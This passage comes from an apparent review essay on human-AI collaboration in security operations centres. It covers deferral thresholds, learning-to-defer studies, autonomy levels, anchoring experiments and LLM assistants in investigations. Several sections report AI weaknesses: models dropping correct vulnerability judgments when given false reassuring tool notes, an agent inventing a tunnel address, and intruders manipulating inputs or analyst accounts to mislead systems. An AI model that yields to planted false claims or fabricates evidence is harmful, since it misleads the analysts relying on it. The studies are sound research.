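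If the system could not ask, it would act when the probability of an attack was above 9.1% and stay silent otherwise. Chowdhury and Tanvir's display used the same threshold, since they also assumed that a missed attack is ten times as bad as a false alarm. Their rule did not include asking, which has the lowest expected loss over most of the probability range.

The rule needs probabilities calibrated to the SOC's own rate of attacks. If the rule uses uncorrected scores from a balanced test set, the system could isolate a server over an alert it should ignore.

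It also needs realistic costs, some of which only people in the organisation know. If the server is about to run the payroll and isolating it needlessly would cost 100, the upper threshold rises from 54% to 86%. A business constraint from the analyst can therefore change the right decision even if the probability of an attack stays the same. If instead the only analyst on shift is slow to answer and an intruder would do 60 of damage in the meantime, the upper threshold falls to 24%.

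Horvitz also recommends that a system do less when it is uncertain, but do it correctly. When LookOut could not work out the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar for the whole week. A security system could similarly block a server's outside connections but leave its internal services running. This option adds a fourth line to the graph.

### When the analyst can be wrong

LookOut could treat the user's answer as final because users know whether they want an appointment. But an analyst has to judge what an intruder may have done, and can get it wrong.

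Suppose she misses 10% of attacks and isolates 5% of healthy servers. When she misses an attack, the cost is 200 instead of 15. The expected cost of asking becomes

1 + p × (0.9 × 15 + 0.1 × 200) + (1 − p) × 0.05 × 20 = 2 + 32.5p.

The thresholds move to 1.2% and 34%. They move further for a tired analyst who misses 30% of attacks and isolates 10% of healthy servers:

| Analyst | Cost of asking | Ignore below | Isolate above |
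|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 1 + 15p | 0.5% | 54% |
| Usually right | 2 + 32.5p | 1.2% | 34% |
| Tired | 3 + 68.5p | 2.3% | 19% |

The system should ask over a narrower range when the analyst is less reliable. For an alert at 40%, it should ask an analyst who is always right, but with either of the other analysts it should isolate the server immediately.

This calculation gives each analyst the same error rates for every alert, which is unrealistic. An analyst who knows that a colleague is doing maintenance on a server will hardly ever mistake that activity for an attack. But she may do little better than guess on an unfamiliar type of network traffic. A good rule would use different error rates for different kinds of alert, and the system would have to learn them from her past decisions.

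### Learning to defer

The simplest way to choose cases for a person to review is to send them the ones where the model is least confident. Researchers call this rejection learning, and it goes back to work by Chow in the 1950s. *FiFAR* (2023), which presents a fraud detection dataset, recounts an objection by Madras and others that this method ignores how well the person will do. They proposed learning to defer, in which the system learns to compare how well the model and the person will do.

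For example, suppose there are 200 alerts and an analyst has time for 100. Half the alerts are odd logins. The model is right about 70% of the time on these and the analyst about 95%, because she can phone the account's owner. The other half concern encrypted traffic, where the model is right 60% of the time and the analyst 50%. Rejection learning sends her the traffic alerts because the model is less accurate on them, and together they get 120 alerts right. The model alone would get 130 right, and sending her the logins instead would raise the total to 155. Choosing which alerts to send her therefore requires knowing her accuracy as well as the model's, since she may be even less accurate where the model is weak.

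Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, give the standard loss function, which training tries to make as small as possible:

L(h, r) = E[ (1 − r(x)) × I(h(x) ≠ y) + r(x) × I(m ≠ y) ].

Here x is the case, y the correct answer, h(x) the model's answer and m the expert's. The deferral rule r(x) is 1 if the system defers and 0 if it doesn't. I(…) is 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over cases. The loss is therefore the share of cases answered wrongly, either by the model or, when the system defers, by the expert. The best rule defers when the expert's chance of being right is at least as high as the probability of the model's most likely answer.

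This loss is hard to minimise directly because it jumps between 0 and 1. A common substitute adds "defer" to the answers the model can give, and training raises the score for "defer" on examples the expert got right.

The basic loss also counts a missed attack and a false alarm as equally bad. *AI, Meet Human* (Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues, 2024), a survey of systems that combine human and machine decisions, allows separate loss functions for the machine and the person. A SOC could use these to include the losses from the server example and the loss from asking the analyst. The result would be Horvitz's rule for an analyst who can make mistakes, with her error rates learned from data.

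Punzi and colleagues also distinguish learning to defer from human oversight, where a person accepts or rejects the machine's answer. In learning to defer, either the machine or the person decides each case. Neither has to explain its reasoning to the other, so the method divides the work without making either side more transparent.

The main practical problem with learning to defer is data. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022), which draws on fraud detection, points out that training requires a human judgment on every example, including easy ones that people would not normally review. Once the system is running, people judge only the deferred cases, which differ from the rest, so the same method can't use those judgments to update the system. *FiFAR* reports that most methods for working with several experts need every expert's judgment on every case, and often ignore how much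 work each person can take on. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) addresses both limits and also accounts for some errors being worse than others.

### L2DHF

Jalalvand, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive alert prioritisation in security operations centres via learning to defer*, designed a system that keeps learning from analysts while it runs. L2DHF, short for learning to defer with human feedback, works as follows:

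1. Four classifiers together give each alert a priority: critical, high, medium, low or normal.
2. If an analyst has already judged a matching alert, the system reuses her priority.
3. For other alerts, a software agent either accepts the classifiers' priority or defers to the analyst.
4. The analyst confirms or corrects the priority, and the agent gains or loses points. Over time it learns which choices earn the most.

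The agent loses 5 points for deferring an alert that the classifiers had right. If they were wrong, it gains points according to the alert's actual severity, from 1 for a normal alert to 9 for a critical one. It gets 0 points when it doesn't defer. Leaving aside later rewards, deferring a critical alert raises the agent's expected score if the chance of a classifier error is above 5/14, or 36%. For a normal alert, the chance must be above 83%. The points serve the same purpose as the dollar costs in the server example.

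The researchers simulated 12 weeks of work on each of two public datasets, UNSW-NB15 and CICIDS2017. There were about 400 alerts an hour, and one analyst could spend 48 minutes of each hour on them. No people took part. The simulated analyst always gave the system the correct priority from the dataset and disclosed nothing else.

Ndichu and colleagues state that the baselines were not disclosed, but the paper names three. One was the classifiers alone, and another was the agent without the classifiers, which left most alerts without any priority. The third was a fixed rule that defers when fewer than three of the four classifiers agree. The results for critical alerts were:

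| | UNSW-NB15: correct | UNSW-NB15: share covered | CICIDS2017: correct | CICIDS2017: share covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers alone | 84.1% | 100% | 62.4% | 100% |
| Fixed agreement rule | 86.4% | 100% | 60.0% | 81% |
| L2DHF | 97.7% | 99.7% | 100% | 63% |

The perfect score on CICIDS2017 covers only the 63% of critical alerts that the agent processed before the analyst's time ran out. The others kept the priorities that the classifiers had assigned. Across all critical alerts, accuracy was roughly 86%, still much better than 62%.

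The paper also reports that the agent's deferrals on UNSW-NB15 fell by 37%, from 16 alerts an hour at the start of the simulation to 10 at the end. The fixed rule deferred fewer alerts than L2DHF on that dataset. On CICIDS2017, L2DHF deferred the fewest, at 13 an hour, but the number did not fall over time.

With an analyst who is never wrong, the system only has to find the classifiers' mistakes. The experiment shows that an agent can learn to do this from feedback, but it leaves out the analyst's weak points, which are the reason for learning to defer. If a real analyst is tired and confirms a wrong priority, the agent loses 5 points for asking and becomes less likely to ask about similar alerts. The system also stores her answer and applies it to every matching alert. Jalalvand and colleagues acknowledge that stored mistakes could make the system less reliable, and suggest regular audits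 or having several analysts review an alert before the system stores the answer.

### When neither side knows the answer

Deferring an alert to an analyst doesn't help if the analyst can't classify it either. *A²C* (Tariq, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2024) adds a third stage for such cases. A component called the rejector first checks whether an alert resembles the classifier's training data. If it does, the classifier labels it. If not, the alert goes to an expert, with the reason for the rejection and the classifier's probabilities. An expert who can't decide can explore the case with an AI collaborator, and each can suggest further analyses to the other, so in principle disclosure runs both ways at this stage.

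The researchers tested the design on KDDCup99, an old collection of network attacks. The classifier knew five types of attack, the most capable simulated expert knew those and ten more, and neither knew the remaining seven. The classifier alone had an F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and wrong labels, of 33.4%. Deferring to the most capable expert raised this only to 35.2%, because the ten extra types made up about 1% of the data. Deferring to an expert who knew only those ten types lowered the score to 32.8%, presumably because the rejector sometimes deferred attacks that the classifier would have recognised.

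The researchers assumed that collaboration would resolve a certain share of the hard cases, but no actual collaboration took place in this experiment. The best score was 65.7% when the assumed share was 50%, and 96.2% when it was 100%. These figures show how much collaboration would improve the score if it worked.

In a second experiment, separate copies of GPT-4 played three analysts and the collaborator, and discussed one example of each of the seven unfamiliar attack types. A correct answer earned one point and a recommendation of caution earned half a point. The best pairs scored six out of seven points (85.7%). But all seven examples were attacks, so a system that labelled everything an attack would have scored 100%. Tariq and colleagues planned to repeat the experiments with human experts.

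### Experts whose reliability changes

An analyst's error rates can also change during a shift. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. The radiologists' specificity, the share of healthy cases they identified correctly, fell from 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. A deferral rule based on their average performance would send them too few cases early on and too many later.

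Mou and colleagues instead let the expert's chance of being right vary over time. One version of their system learns a separate deferral rule for each position in a sequence of cases. Another uses a recurrent neural network, which carries information forward from earlier cases, including whether the expert's last checked answer was correct.

The researchers tested both versions on images, chest X-rays and hate speech, but not on security alerts. The experts were simulated, and in the image test their accuracy was based on the records of three real annotators. In that test, the recurrent version improved the system's accuracy by 0.9 to 3.3 percentage points over ordinary learning to defer. When the researchers replayed the annotators' actual answers, the gains were 0.8, 1.8 and 3.8 points, though the smallest could be due to chance. On chest X-rays, a measure of how well the system ranks cases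 rose from 0.79 to 0.84, out of a maximum of 1, but the researchers had exaggerated the experts' fatigue to make differences between the methods easier to see.

Most of the gain in the image test came from the pattern learned in training. Withholding all feedback on the expert's recent answers reduced the gain by at most 0.36 points. Feedback mattered more when the expert suddenly did worse than the pattern predicted. A SOC might therefore get much of the benefit by having the system ask analysts less often late in a shift, without tracking each analyst's mistakes in real time. But it would still need good records to learn the pattern, and SOCs seldom find out whether a closed alert was an attack.

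The system gets an analyst's answers only on the cases it defers to her, so if it stops deferring when she is tired, it can't detect when she has recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest occasionally deferring a case to check. Deciding when to ask analysts for feedback is a separate problem. *PACT* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) adds a controller to an existing alert classifier to determine when to request labels where attacks are rare.

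Mou and colleagues also warn that employers could use records of how often experts are correct to monitor them. If the system wrongly classifies an expert as having become unreliable, it takes over more cases, reducing human oversight just when its own assessment is wrong. Mou and colleagues recommend using the records only for deferral and letting experts override the system.

### Learned rules or fixed levels?

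A SOC can avoid this complexity by deciding in advance how much the system may do alone. Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers*, define five levels of autonomy, modelled on the levels for self-driving cars:

| Level | What the system does | What analysts do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing automatic | Review logs and respond by hand |
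| 1 | Scores alerts and recommends actions | Make every decision |
| 2 | Starts routine responses, but waits for approval of critical ones | Approve or reject, for example, isolating a critical server |
| 3 | Carries out defined tasks, such as isolating an infected laptop | Supervise and handle exceptions |
| 4 | Handles detection, response and recovery | Audit decisions and set policy |

The levels are not completely fixed, because the framework lets autonomy rise as the system earns trust. Mohsin and colleagues calculate autonomy as

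A = 1 − (λ₁C + λ₂R) × (1 − T),

where C is the complexity of the task, R its risk and T the trust in the system, each between 0 and 1, and the two λs are weights. Take a critical server with a complexity of 0.6 and a risk of 1, and set both weights to 0.5. If trust is 0.5, autonomy is 0.6, which is level 2, and the system must wait for approval. If trust rises to 0.75, autonomy becomes 0.8, which is level 3.

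The formula needs further limits before it is used to set permissions. When trust reaches 1, autonomy is also 1, however risky the task. Trust is a weighted sum of explainability, past performance and certainty, so a clearer display could give the system more autonomy without making it more accurate. The formula also has no term for how reliable the analyst is.

Learned rules have the advantage that they can adapt. If the server is 90% likely to be under attack, isolating it immediately has an expected loss of 2. Asking the analyst, who is usually right, has an expected loss of about 31, because the intruder gains time and she sometimes misses the attack. A level 2 rule for critical servers still requires approval. It also requires the same approval at nine in the morning and at the end of a night shift, even if the analyst's judgment has changed.

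Fixed levels make the system predictable. Analysts know before a shift begins which servers the system may isolate, and after a mistake the SOC can establish who approved the action. With a learned rule, an alert at 25% might lead to a question early in the shift and to immediate isolation six hours later, without anyone having chosen that change. Required approval also limits the damage from a badly estimated probability, including one that an attacker has manipulated to get a healthy server isolated. But this protection depends on analysts having time to check. If they approve a hundred requests a shift without looking, they are responsible for decisions they don't really control.

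None of these papers compares learned rules with fixed autonomy levels in a working SOC. The closest evidence is a simulation in which L2DHF outperformed the fixed agreement rule, but it assumed an analyst who was always right. Until there is better evidence, it seems sensible to require approval for actions on the few machines whose loss would stop the business and let an adaptive rule handle the rest. Horvitz's rule has an advantage over a trained agent because the values it assigns to outcomes are written down. An analyst can check the arithmetic, point out that payroll runs tonight, and see how that changes the threshold.

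She also needs to see the current thresholds to interpret the system's silence. In the server example, the system would ask a fresh analyst about an alert at 2% but close the same alert without asking a tired one. If the display doesn't show that the rule has changed, she may think she is getting fewer questions because there is less suspicious activity.

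## How two judgments are combined, and who speaks first

When a detection system refers an alert to an analyst, the SOC has two judgments of the same case. Together they can be more reliable than either one alone, but only if the analyst contributes something the system hasn't taken into account. That becomes less likely if she sees the system's verdict before she looks at the case.

### Multiplying the odds

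Suppose 50 of every 10,000 logins are thefts, a probability of 0.5%, or odds of 1 to 199. The system raises an alert for every theft and for 2% of harmless logins, so an alert is 50 times more likely for a theft than for a harmless login. Multiplying the odds by 50 gives 50 to 199, so the probability that a login with an alert is a theft is about 20%.

An analyst then learns that someone phoned the help desk the day before to reset the account's password. Suppose such a call is ten times likelier before a theft than before a harmless login. The system has no access to help desk records, and assume that the call has no connection with how odd the login looks. The SOC can then multiply again:

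1/199 × 50 × 10 = 500/199,

which is a probability of about 72%.

Now suppose she only rereads the login record, notices the same foreign country and agrees that it looks suspicious. The probability stays at about 20%, because the system's estimate already accounts for the country. Someone who mistakes her agreement for a new finding and multiplies the odds by ten will put the probability at 72%.

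Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, analyse this mistake, which economists call correlation neglect. In their mathematical model, a person and an AI each draw on part of a common pool of information, and the person treats the AI's advice as if it were entirely new. The consequences depend on how much of the AI's information the person already has:

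- If the overlap is small, the advice helps even someone who makes this mistake.
- If it is moderate, advice from a weak AI leads to worse decisions than no advice at all, and only a better AI makes up for the double counting.
- If it is large, the person with AI advice is never the best choice. The person alone does better while the AI is weak, and the AI alone does better once it is strong.

In all three cases the AI alone eventually does best if it keeps improving and people don't learn to use it better. The model involves no experiment, but it suggests where analysts can still contribute. An analyst who phones the help desk overlaps much less with the system than one who rereads the logs it has already processed.

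### Correlated errors

Two judges can also make the same mistakes without either copying the other. Suppose an analyst working alone marks 80% of thefts and 8% of harmless logins as suspicious, again a ratio of ten. The system's 249 alerts consist of 50 thefts and 199 harmless logins. If her errors were independent of the system's, she would mark 40 of the thefts and about 16 of the harmless logins, so about 72% of the logins she marked would be thefts.

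But these 199 harmless logins are the odd-looking ones, and they may mislead her for the same reasons they misled the system. If she marks 40% of them, or about 80, only 40 of the 120 marked logins (33%) are thefts. She may be as accurate as before on logins in general, but her second opinion is less useful here because her errors are correlated with the system's.

In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) measured this kind of correlation. They asked 145 people to sort distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as bear or oven, and to rate their confidence as low, medium or high. Five image classifiers sorted the same photographs. The researchers estimated how closely two judges' underlying confidence rose and fell together, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a classifier,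 compared with about 0.7 between two people and 0.65 to 0.75 between two classifiers.

Software then combined the judgments in pairs, and neither judge saw the other's answer. A person paired with a classifier could outperform two people or two classifiers, even when the classifier was less accurate than the person, but only if their accuracy was fairly similar. Confidence ratings also helped. For the most distorted photographs, the combined answer was right 63.6% of the time when the software had only the two labels, and 68.6% when it also had the person's confidence rating. Adding the classifier's probabilities and a correction for each judge's typical mistakes raised this to 74.8%.

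So it may be worth asking analysts for a one-word confidence rating, which takes a second or two. Estimating the correlation would be harder in a SOC than with photographs, because it requires many cases with known answers.

Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, show that if an AI tends to be right where the person is wrong, some ways of using its predictions guarantee better decisions on average. But *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found relatively few cases in which people could correct the AI's errors. A second opinion from an analyst may therefore change the answer only occasionally, and the SOC has to work out when to trust it.

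### What disclosure does to a second opinion

Disclosure can prevent double counting. If the system lists the foreign country and the new device as its reasons, the analyst knows not to count them again and can look for other evidence. If she tells the system about the help desk call, it gains a fact it could not have found. But once she has seen the verdict, she may look mainly for evidence that supports it, and then her opinion is no longer independent.

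*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) examined how an AI's answer influences experts. Twenty-eight pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI's estimate. The AI made them more accurate overall, but wrong advice overturned initially correct estimates at a rate of about 7%. The AI's estimate influenced the final one almost as much as the expert's own earlier estimate did, and time pressure increased that influence. Time pressure did not make wrong advice overturn correct estimates more often, but it made the resulting errors larger.

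The researchers call this influence "anchoring", though it isn't necessarily irrational. They note that giving independent, well-intentioned advice about half the weight is generally reasonable. The harm came when the advice was wrong. More experienced experts relied on the AI less, and senior analysts may too.

### Committing to an answer first

One way to protect the analyst's independence is to have her record an answer before she sees the system's. This is a cognitive forcing technique, which means it makes people think before they accept a suggestion. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos compared several such techniques in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). In their online experiment, 199 people looked at photographs of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to reduce carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Disclosure went only from the AI to the participants.

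In the ordinary conditions, participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. In the forcing conditions, they had to answer first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
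| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of correct answers when the AI was wrong, but people without AI still did much better on those meals. Overall accuracy was almost the same with and without forcing, so participants must have lost about as much by rejecting good suggestions as they gained by rejecting bad ones. A SOC might still accept that tradeoff if the bad suggestion is to close an alert about a real attack. The three forcing techniques did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that committing to an answer first works better than a delay.

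The delay also slows analysts down. Thirty seconds on each of 200 alerts adds up to 100 minutes. Committing to a judgment first can take even longer, because the analyst has to investigate enough to form an opinion.

Results from professional settings are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of psychiatric violence-risk decisions with 373 participants, in which three forcing techniques failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations, especially among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial with clinicians, used a GPT model customised for collaboration and compared having the AI give its opinion first with having it go second. Clinicians' diagnostic scores were 9.9 points higher than with conventional resources when the AI went first, and 6.8 points higher when it went second. The difference between the two orders was not statistically significant,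 so the trial doesn't support making clinicians commit first. In both orders, the display showed a synthesis and critique of the clinician's and the AI's opinions, so disclosure ran in both directions.

In two-way designs, committing first also records what the person thought before the system influenced them. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes a protocol in which an accountant writes down an estimate, the main evidence for it and a confidence from 0% to 100% before seeing the language model's answer. A similar record from a security analyst would contain much of the information the system needs from her. The paper leaves open whether committing first reduces harmful reliance on the AI or makes people cling to their own mistakes.

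### Evidence without a verdict

A system can also withhold its verdict altogether. Miller proposed this in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) and called it evaluative AI. The system may rule out unlikely options, but the person chooses which of the remaining ones to explore, and the system supplies evidence for and against each. For a suspicious login, it would list the evidence for "stolen password" and for "employee travelling" without choosing between them. ContextBuddy similarly suggests context and leaves the verdict to the analyst.

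Le, Miller and colleagues tested the idea in *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) with 302 people online, who judged whether houses had sold for a low, medium or high price. One group saw the AI's prediction and the evidence behind it. Another saw the evidence for and against all three prices, but no prediction. When the AI was wrong, participants who saw no prediction gave the same answer as the AI in 53% of cases, compared with 74% for those who saw one. The group without a prediction also gave somewhat better probability estimates, and both groups took about 18 minutes to complete the whole task. However, participants without a prediction disagreed with the AI more often when it was right, in 24% of cases instead of 18%.

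That trade looks good partly because the researchers chose 12 houses on which the AI was wrong half the time. If the AI had been right nine times out of ten and people had reacted the same way, hiding its prediction would have lost about 6 correct answers per 100 decisions and prevented at most 2 wrong ones. Withholding a reliable detection system's verdict could therefore do more harm than good, unless the errors this prevents are much more serious than the ones it causes.

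Evidence can also mislead people when it comes without a verdict. For one house, the evidence clearly favored a medium price, and all the participants who saw the evidence for every option chose medium, but the correct answer was high. An intruder who can alter the logs could deliberately mislead analysts in the same way.

A second experiment had a less favourable result. In *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, Kornowicz (2024) asked 375 people to estimate the probability that each of four individuals earned more than the median income. He scored the estimates by their average squared difference from the truth, so lower scores are better and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

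| What participants saw | Average score | Time per case (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation only | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence only | 0.185 | 56 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence on request, no recommendation | 0.230 | 52 |

The evaluative design, in the last row, had the worst average score, but none of the differences in score were statistically significant. The differences in time were clearer. The evaluative design added about 10 seconds per case compared with no AI or a recommendation alone. Only 63% of participants in that group opened the evidence for every case. In the house-price experiment, the evidence was already on the screen, which could help explain the better result. Analysts at Sandia also made little use of explanations they had to open, so a SOC that withholds the verdict should probably display the evidence by default.

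### When both sides give reasons

In the designs so far, the AI mostly doesn't respond to the person's reasons. Ma, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Human-AI Deliberation*, built a system that does, and their experiment comes close to a direct test of mutual disclosure, though outside security. Participants decided whether a university would admit applicants to a graduate programme. The AI was a conventional prediction model, with GPT-3.5 handling the conversation. It worked in four steps:

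1. The participant states how much each attribute, such as the applicant's grades, raises or lowers the chance of admission.
2. The AI reveals its own figures and points out large disagreements.
3. The two discuss these attributes. The AI takes its facts from the prediction model and its training data.
4. Either side can revise its figures.

The AI revises its opinion with a formula. Let U be the AI's uncertainty and S the strength of the participant's argument, each between 0 and 1. Then

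new opinion = [(1 − U) × AI's opinion + S × participant's opinion] / (1 − U + S).

Suppose the AI estimates that an applicant's grades add 13 points to the chance of admission, and the participant estimates that they subtract 5. If U is 0.2 and S is 0.8, the two estimates have equal weight and the AI's estimate moves to +4. GPT-3.5 determines S by grading the argument on nine criteria, such as clarity, logic and evidence, so a wrong estimate that is argued well can move the AI's estimate further than a correct one that is expressed badly.

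The researchers compared this system with an ordinary AI that showed its prediction and explanation, and with people working alone. The 153 participants had all been admitted to a graduate programme but were not admissions staff. Participants in both AI groups had to give their own answer first, so comparing those groups shows what discussion adds when people answer first.

| | Alone | Ordinary explanations | Deliberation |
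|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | – | 52.4% | 59.8% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 65% | 47% |
| Rejected the AI when it was right | – | 29% | 32% |
| Trust in the AI (1–7) | – | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| Median time per decision (seconds) | 23 | 33 | 236 |

Deliberation was significantly more accurate than ordinary explanations, but not significantly more than working alone. It took about seven times as long as ordinary explanations. For 200 alerts a day, deliberation would take about 13 hours instead of 2, so a SOC could use it only for a few difficult cases.

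Ma and colleagues had deliberately chosen four difficult applicants, on whom the AI was right only about half the time. With two possible answers, that is no better than chance, so participants lost no accuracy by trusting it less. The researchers acknowledge that the result may not hold for a more accurate AI.

Of the 48 participants who deliberated, 15 identified biases in the AI's opinions that a verdict alone would have hidden. Because of bias in its training data, the AI gave applicants from the United States 11 extra points and subtracted 4 from applicants from Asia. An analyst could discover through similar discussions that a system treats every login from a particular country as suspicious.

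Participants were less sure about the AI's revisions. Eleven thought it revised its judgment too much, and 13 didn't understand why or how the judgment had changed. Some began to doubt its original judgment. If a detection system lowers its estimate after an analyst objects, it should therefore show which fact changed the estimate.

The experiment can't separate the effects of the two directions of disclosure. Participants who deliberated explained their reasoning, received more information from the AI and spent longer thinking, and any of these could account for the improvement. Separating the two directions would require at least four groups, in which the AI either does or doesn't explain itself and either does or doesn't receive the person's reasons. Keeping the time the same in every group would also help.

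### When the model gives way

Disclosure from analyst to system creates the opposite risk, that a language model accepts a mistaken statement and abandons a correct judgment. The closest evidence in security comes from *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, October 2026), which tested notes attributed to software tools rather than statements by analysts. Language models were asked whether pieces of C and C++ code were vulnerable. Each piece came with notes in the style of a static-analysis tool, which examines code without running it. Some notes were true, while others falsely claimed that a necessary safety check was present or missing. The models could have refuted the false notes by reading the code.

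The researchers tested eleven model configurations from four vendors. Models detected up to 19 percentage points less of the vulnerable code when given false assurances than when given true notes about the same operations. False alarms never significantly reduced accuracy, and sometimes improved it. One DeepSeek model's accuracy on safe code, for example, rose from 67% with true notes to 79% with false alarms. The model looked for the supposedly missing check and found it. It disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances.

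When the researchers asked the same model to check claims in a separate test, it refuted 76% of those in false assurances and 79% of those in false alarms. Its main weakness was that it often didn't check reassuring statements unless told to. This matters for a SOC because much of what analysts would tell a system is reassuring, such as "the clerk is travelling" or "that server is under maintenance". If such a statement is wrong, or comes from an intruder using an analyst's account, the system may close the alert for a real attack.

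Liu and Gao's experiment doesn't test whether models defer more or less to an analyst than to a tool. They cite earlier research in which language models tended to agree with their users and often abandoned correct answers when challenged, even with invalid arguments. That suggests that models could defer to analysts at least as much as to tools.

They also tried several remedies. Rewording the assurances as claims to verify raised accuracy by 18 points at first, but on new code the gain was much smaller and no longer significant. Having the model commit to a verdict before it saw the notes made true notes more useful, but did little against false assurances. The most successful remedy was a separate call to the model that checked each note against the code and listed any that the code contradicted. On 300 new pairs of vulnerable and repaired code, this raised the DeepSeek model's accuracy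 under false assurances from 54% to 66%, with no loss when the notes were true. A second model improved by only 6 points, which could be due to chance. The method doubles the number of model calls, though the additional ones are short.

A detection system could check an analyst's statements in the same way if it has records to check them against, such as a travel booking or a maintenance schedule. It can't check what the clerk's manager said on the phone, so it should at least record who reported the conversation and keep its own earlier estimate visible.

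## Language-model assistants in live investigations

An analyst and a language model can exchange evidence and corrections throughout an investigation. Some assistants only answer questions about what the analyst pastes into a chat window, while others are agents that search the SOC's logs themselves.

### A tunnel alert

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) reproduces a real alert from a university SOC where Banstola, Irving and colleagues built an agent called the Companion. A computer on the campus network had contacted a Cloudflare tunnel, which makes a service on a private network reachable from the internet. Attackers use these tunnels to control machines they have broken into, but students also set them up for their own purposes. The investigation below combines this alert with mistakes and corrections from several tickets.

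The analyst enters the ticket number and her hypothesis that a student is running the tunnel. The agent looks up the outside address in threat databases, searches the SIEM for the campus machine that contacted it, and uses network records to find the machine's owner. Each query appears on the screen with its raw result. The agent then drafts a report in which it labels the alert "uncertain" and recommends isolating the machine.

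According to the draft, Microsoft Defender, which monitors individual computers, recorded nothing. But the analyst sees from the query that the agent searched only a different log, so she tells it to search Defender's own records over a longer period. The draft also lists a second tunnel address as suspicious. She asks where the address came from and finds that no search returned it and the model made it up. Finally, she explains that students on this network often run tunnels, and the agent changes its verdict to benign.

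| What is disclosed | To whom | What remains for the next case |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis that a student runs the tunnel | Agent | Nothing, unless someone saves it |
| Queries, raw results and sources | Analyst | A transcript that people can read |
| Draft verdict and recommendation | Analyst | Whatever she keeps in the closing report |
| Correction to the Defender search | Agent | A regular step, if she adds it to the system prompt |
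| Students often run tunnels | Agent | A standing fact, if she adds it to the system prompt |

The system prompt is the set of instructions the model receives at the start of every investigation. In the Companion, analysts could edit it, save several named versions and switch between them. A correction made only in the conversation did not affect later tickets.

This loss caused problems with tunnel alerts. Over three months in 2026, the Companion labeled 40 alerts uncertain, and analysts closed 26 of them as benign, including 15 tunnel alerts. The analysts knew that student tunnels were common, but none of the Companion's tools could provide this information. A sentence in the shared prompt could have supplied it, along with an instruction to check whether the machine belongs to a student and to look for other suspicious activity.

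Real analysts explained themselves much less than the one in the example. They sent further messages on only 17 of 108 tickets, most often to ask for raw evidence or a different format. On three tickets they supplied local knowledge, and on four they pasted in data that the tools could not fetch. They were more likely to correct the closing report by hand. On 12 tickets they added details about a device, user or network traffic that the Companion had failed to find, but the Companion did not learn from these additions.

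### What analysts ask for

Exchanges were also typically brief in a larger study of a simpler assistant. *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) analysed 3,090 queries that 45 analysts at the security company eSentire sent to GPT-4 over ten months, from May 2023 to March 2024. The analysts could ask anything they liked through a chat window.

The most common use, at 31% of queries, was to understand, analyse or write commands. An analyst who found an unfamiliar command in a log would paste it in and ask what it did. Another 22% of queries concerned writing, such as rephrasing an incident description, and 11% concerned code, scripts or search patterns. Analysts asked for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious, in only about 4% of queries.

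The paper reports that 41% of interactions were one-off, which is a share of queries rather than of conversations. The other 59% formed 532 conversations, three-quarters of which contained only two or three queries. If each one-off query counts as a conversation, about 70% of conversations ended after a single query.

Analysts and the assistant shared information with each other, but analysts usually shared a command and a question rather than what they suspected. The model was not trained on anything they wrote, so their corrections could not improve its answers in later conversations.

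Singh and colleagues conclude that analysts prefer evidence to recommendations and want to make the decisions themselves. That may be right, but the study's set-up also discouraged requests for verdicts. GPT-4 had no access to the SOC's systems or the internet, and company policy barred analysts from submitting confidential data, so the model would rarely have had enough information to judge an alert. GPT-4 also often pointed out suspicious behaviour when explaining commands, so an analyst could get something close to a verdict without asking for one.

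One analyst sent about a sixth of the queries, while 34 of the 45 used the model only lightly. Leaving out the heaviest users did not change which tasks were most common. Daily queries rose from fewer than 10 in the first months to more than 30 in early 2024. Thirteen analysts stopped within a month or two, most without any sign of frustration, though one stopped after two wrong answers in a row. The study did not measure whether GPT-4's answers were correct or led to better decisions. CSIRO, the Australian research agency that supported the study, plans a follow-up with two years of data and analysts' accounts of their experience.

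A similar preference for limited tasks appears in online discussions. In *Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break*, Nath, Huang and colleagues (2026) analysed 892 posts from three Reddit cybersecurity forums, written between December 2022 and September 2025. The posts discussed incident response and triage more than any other use. But when people described tools they had adopted, they talked more about lower-risk tasks whose results they could control and check easily. They rarely described letting a model handle an incident from start to finish. The researchers could not verify who wrote the posts, and Reddit users may follow new technology more closely than most analysts do.

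### Correcting a draft

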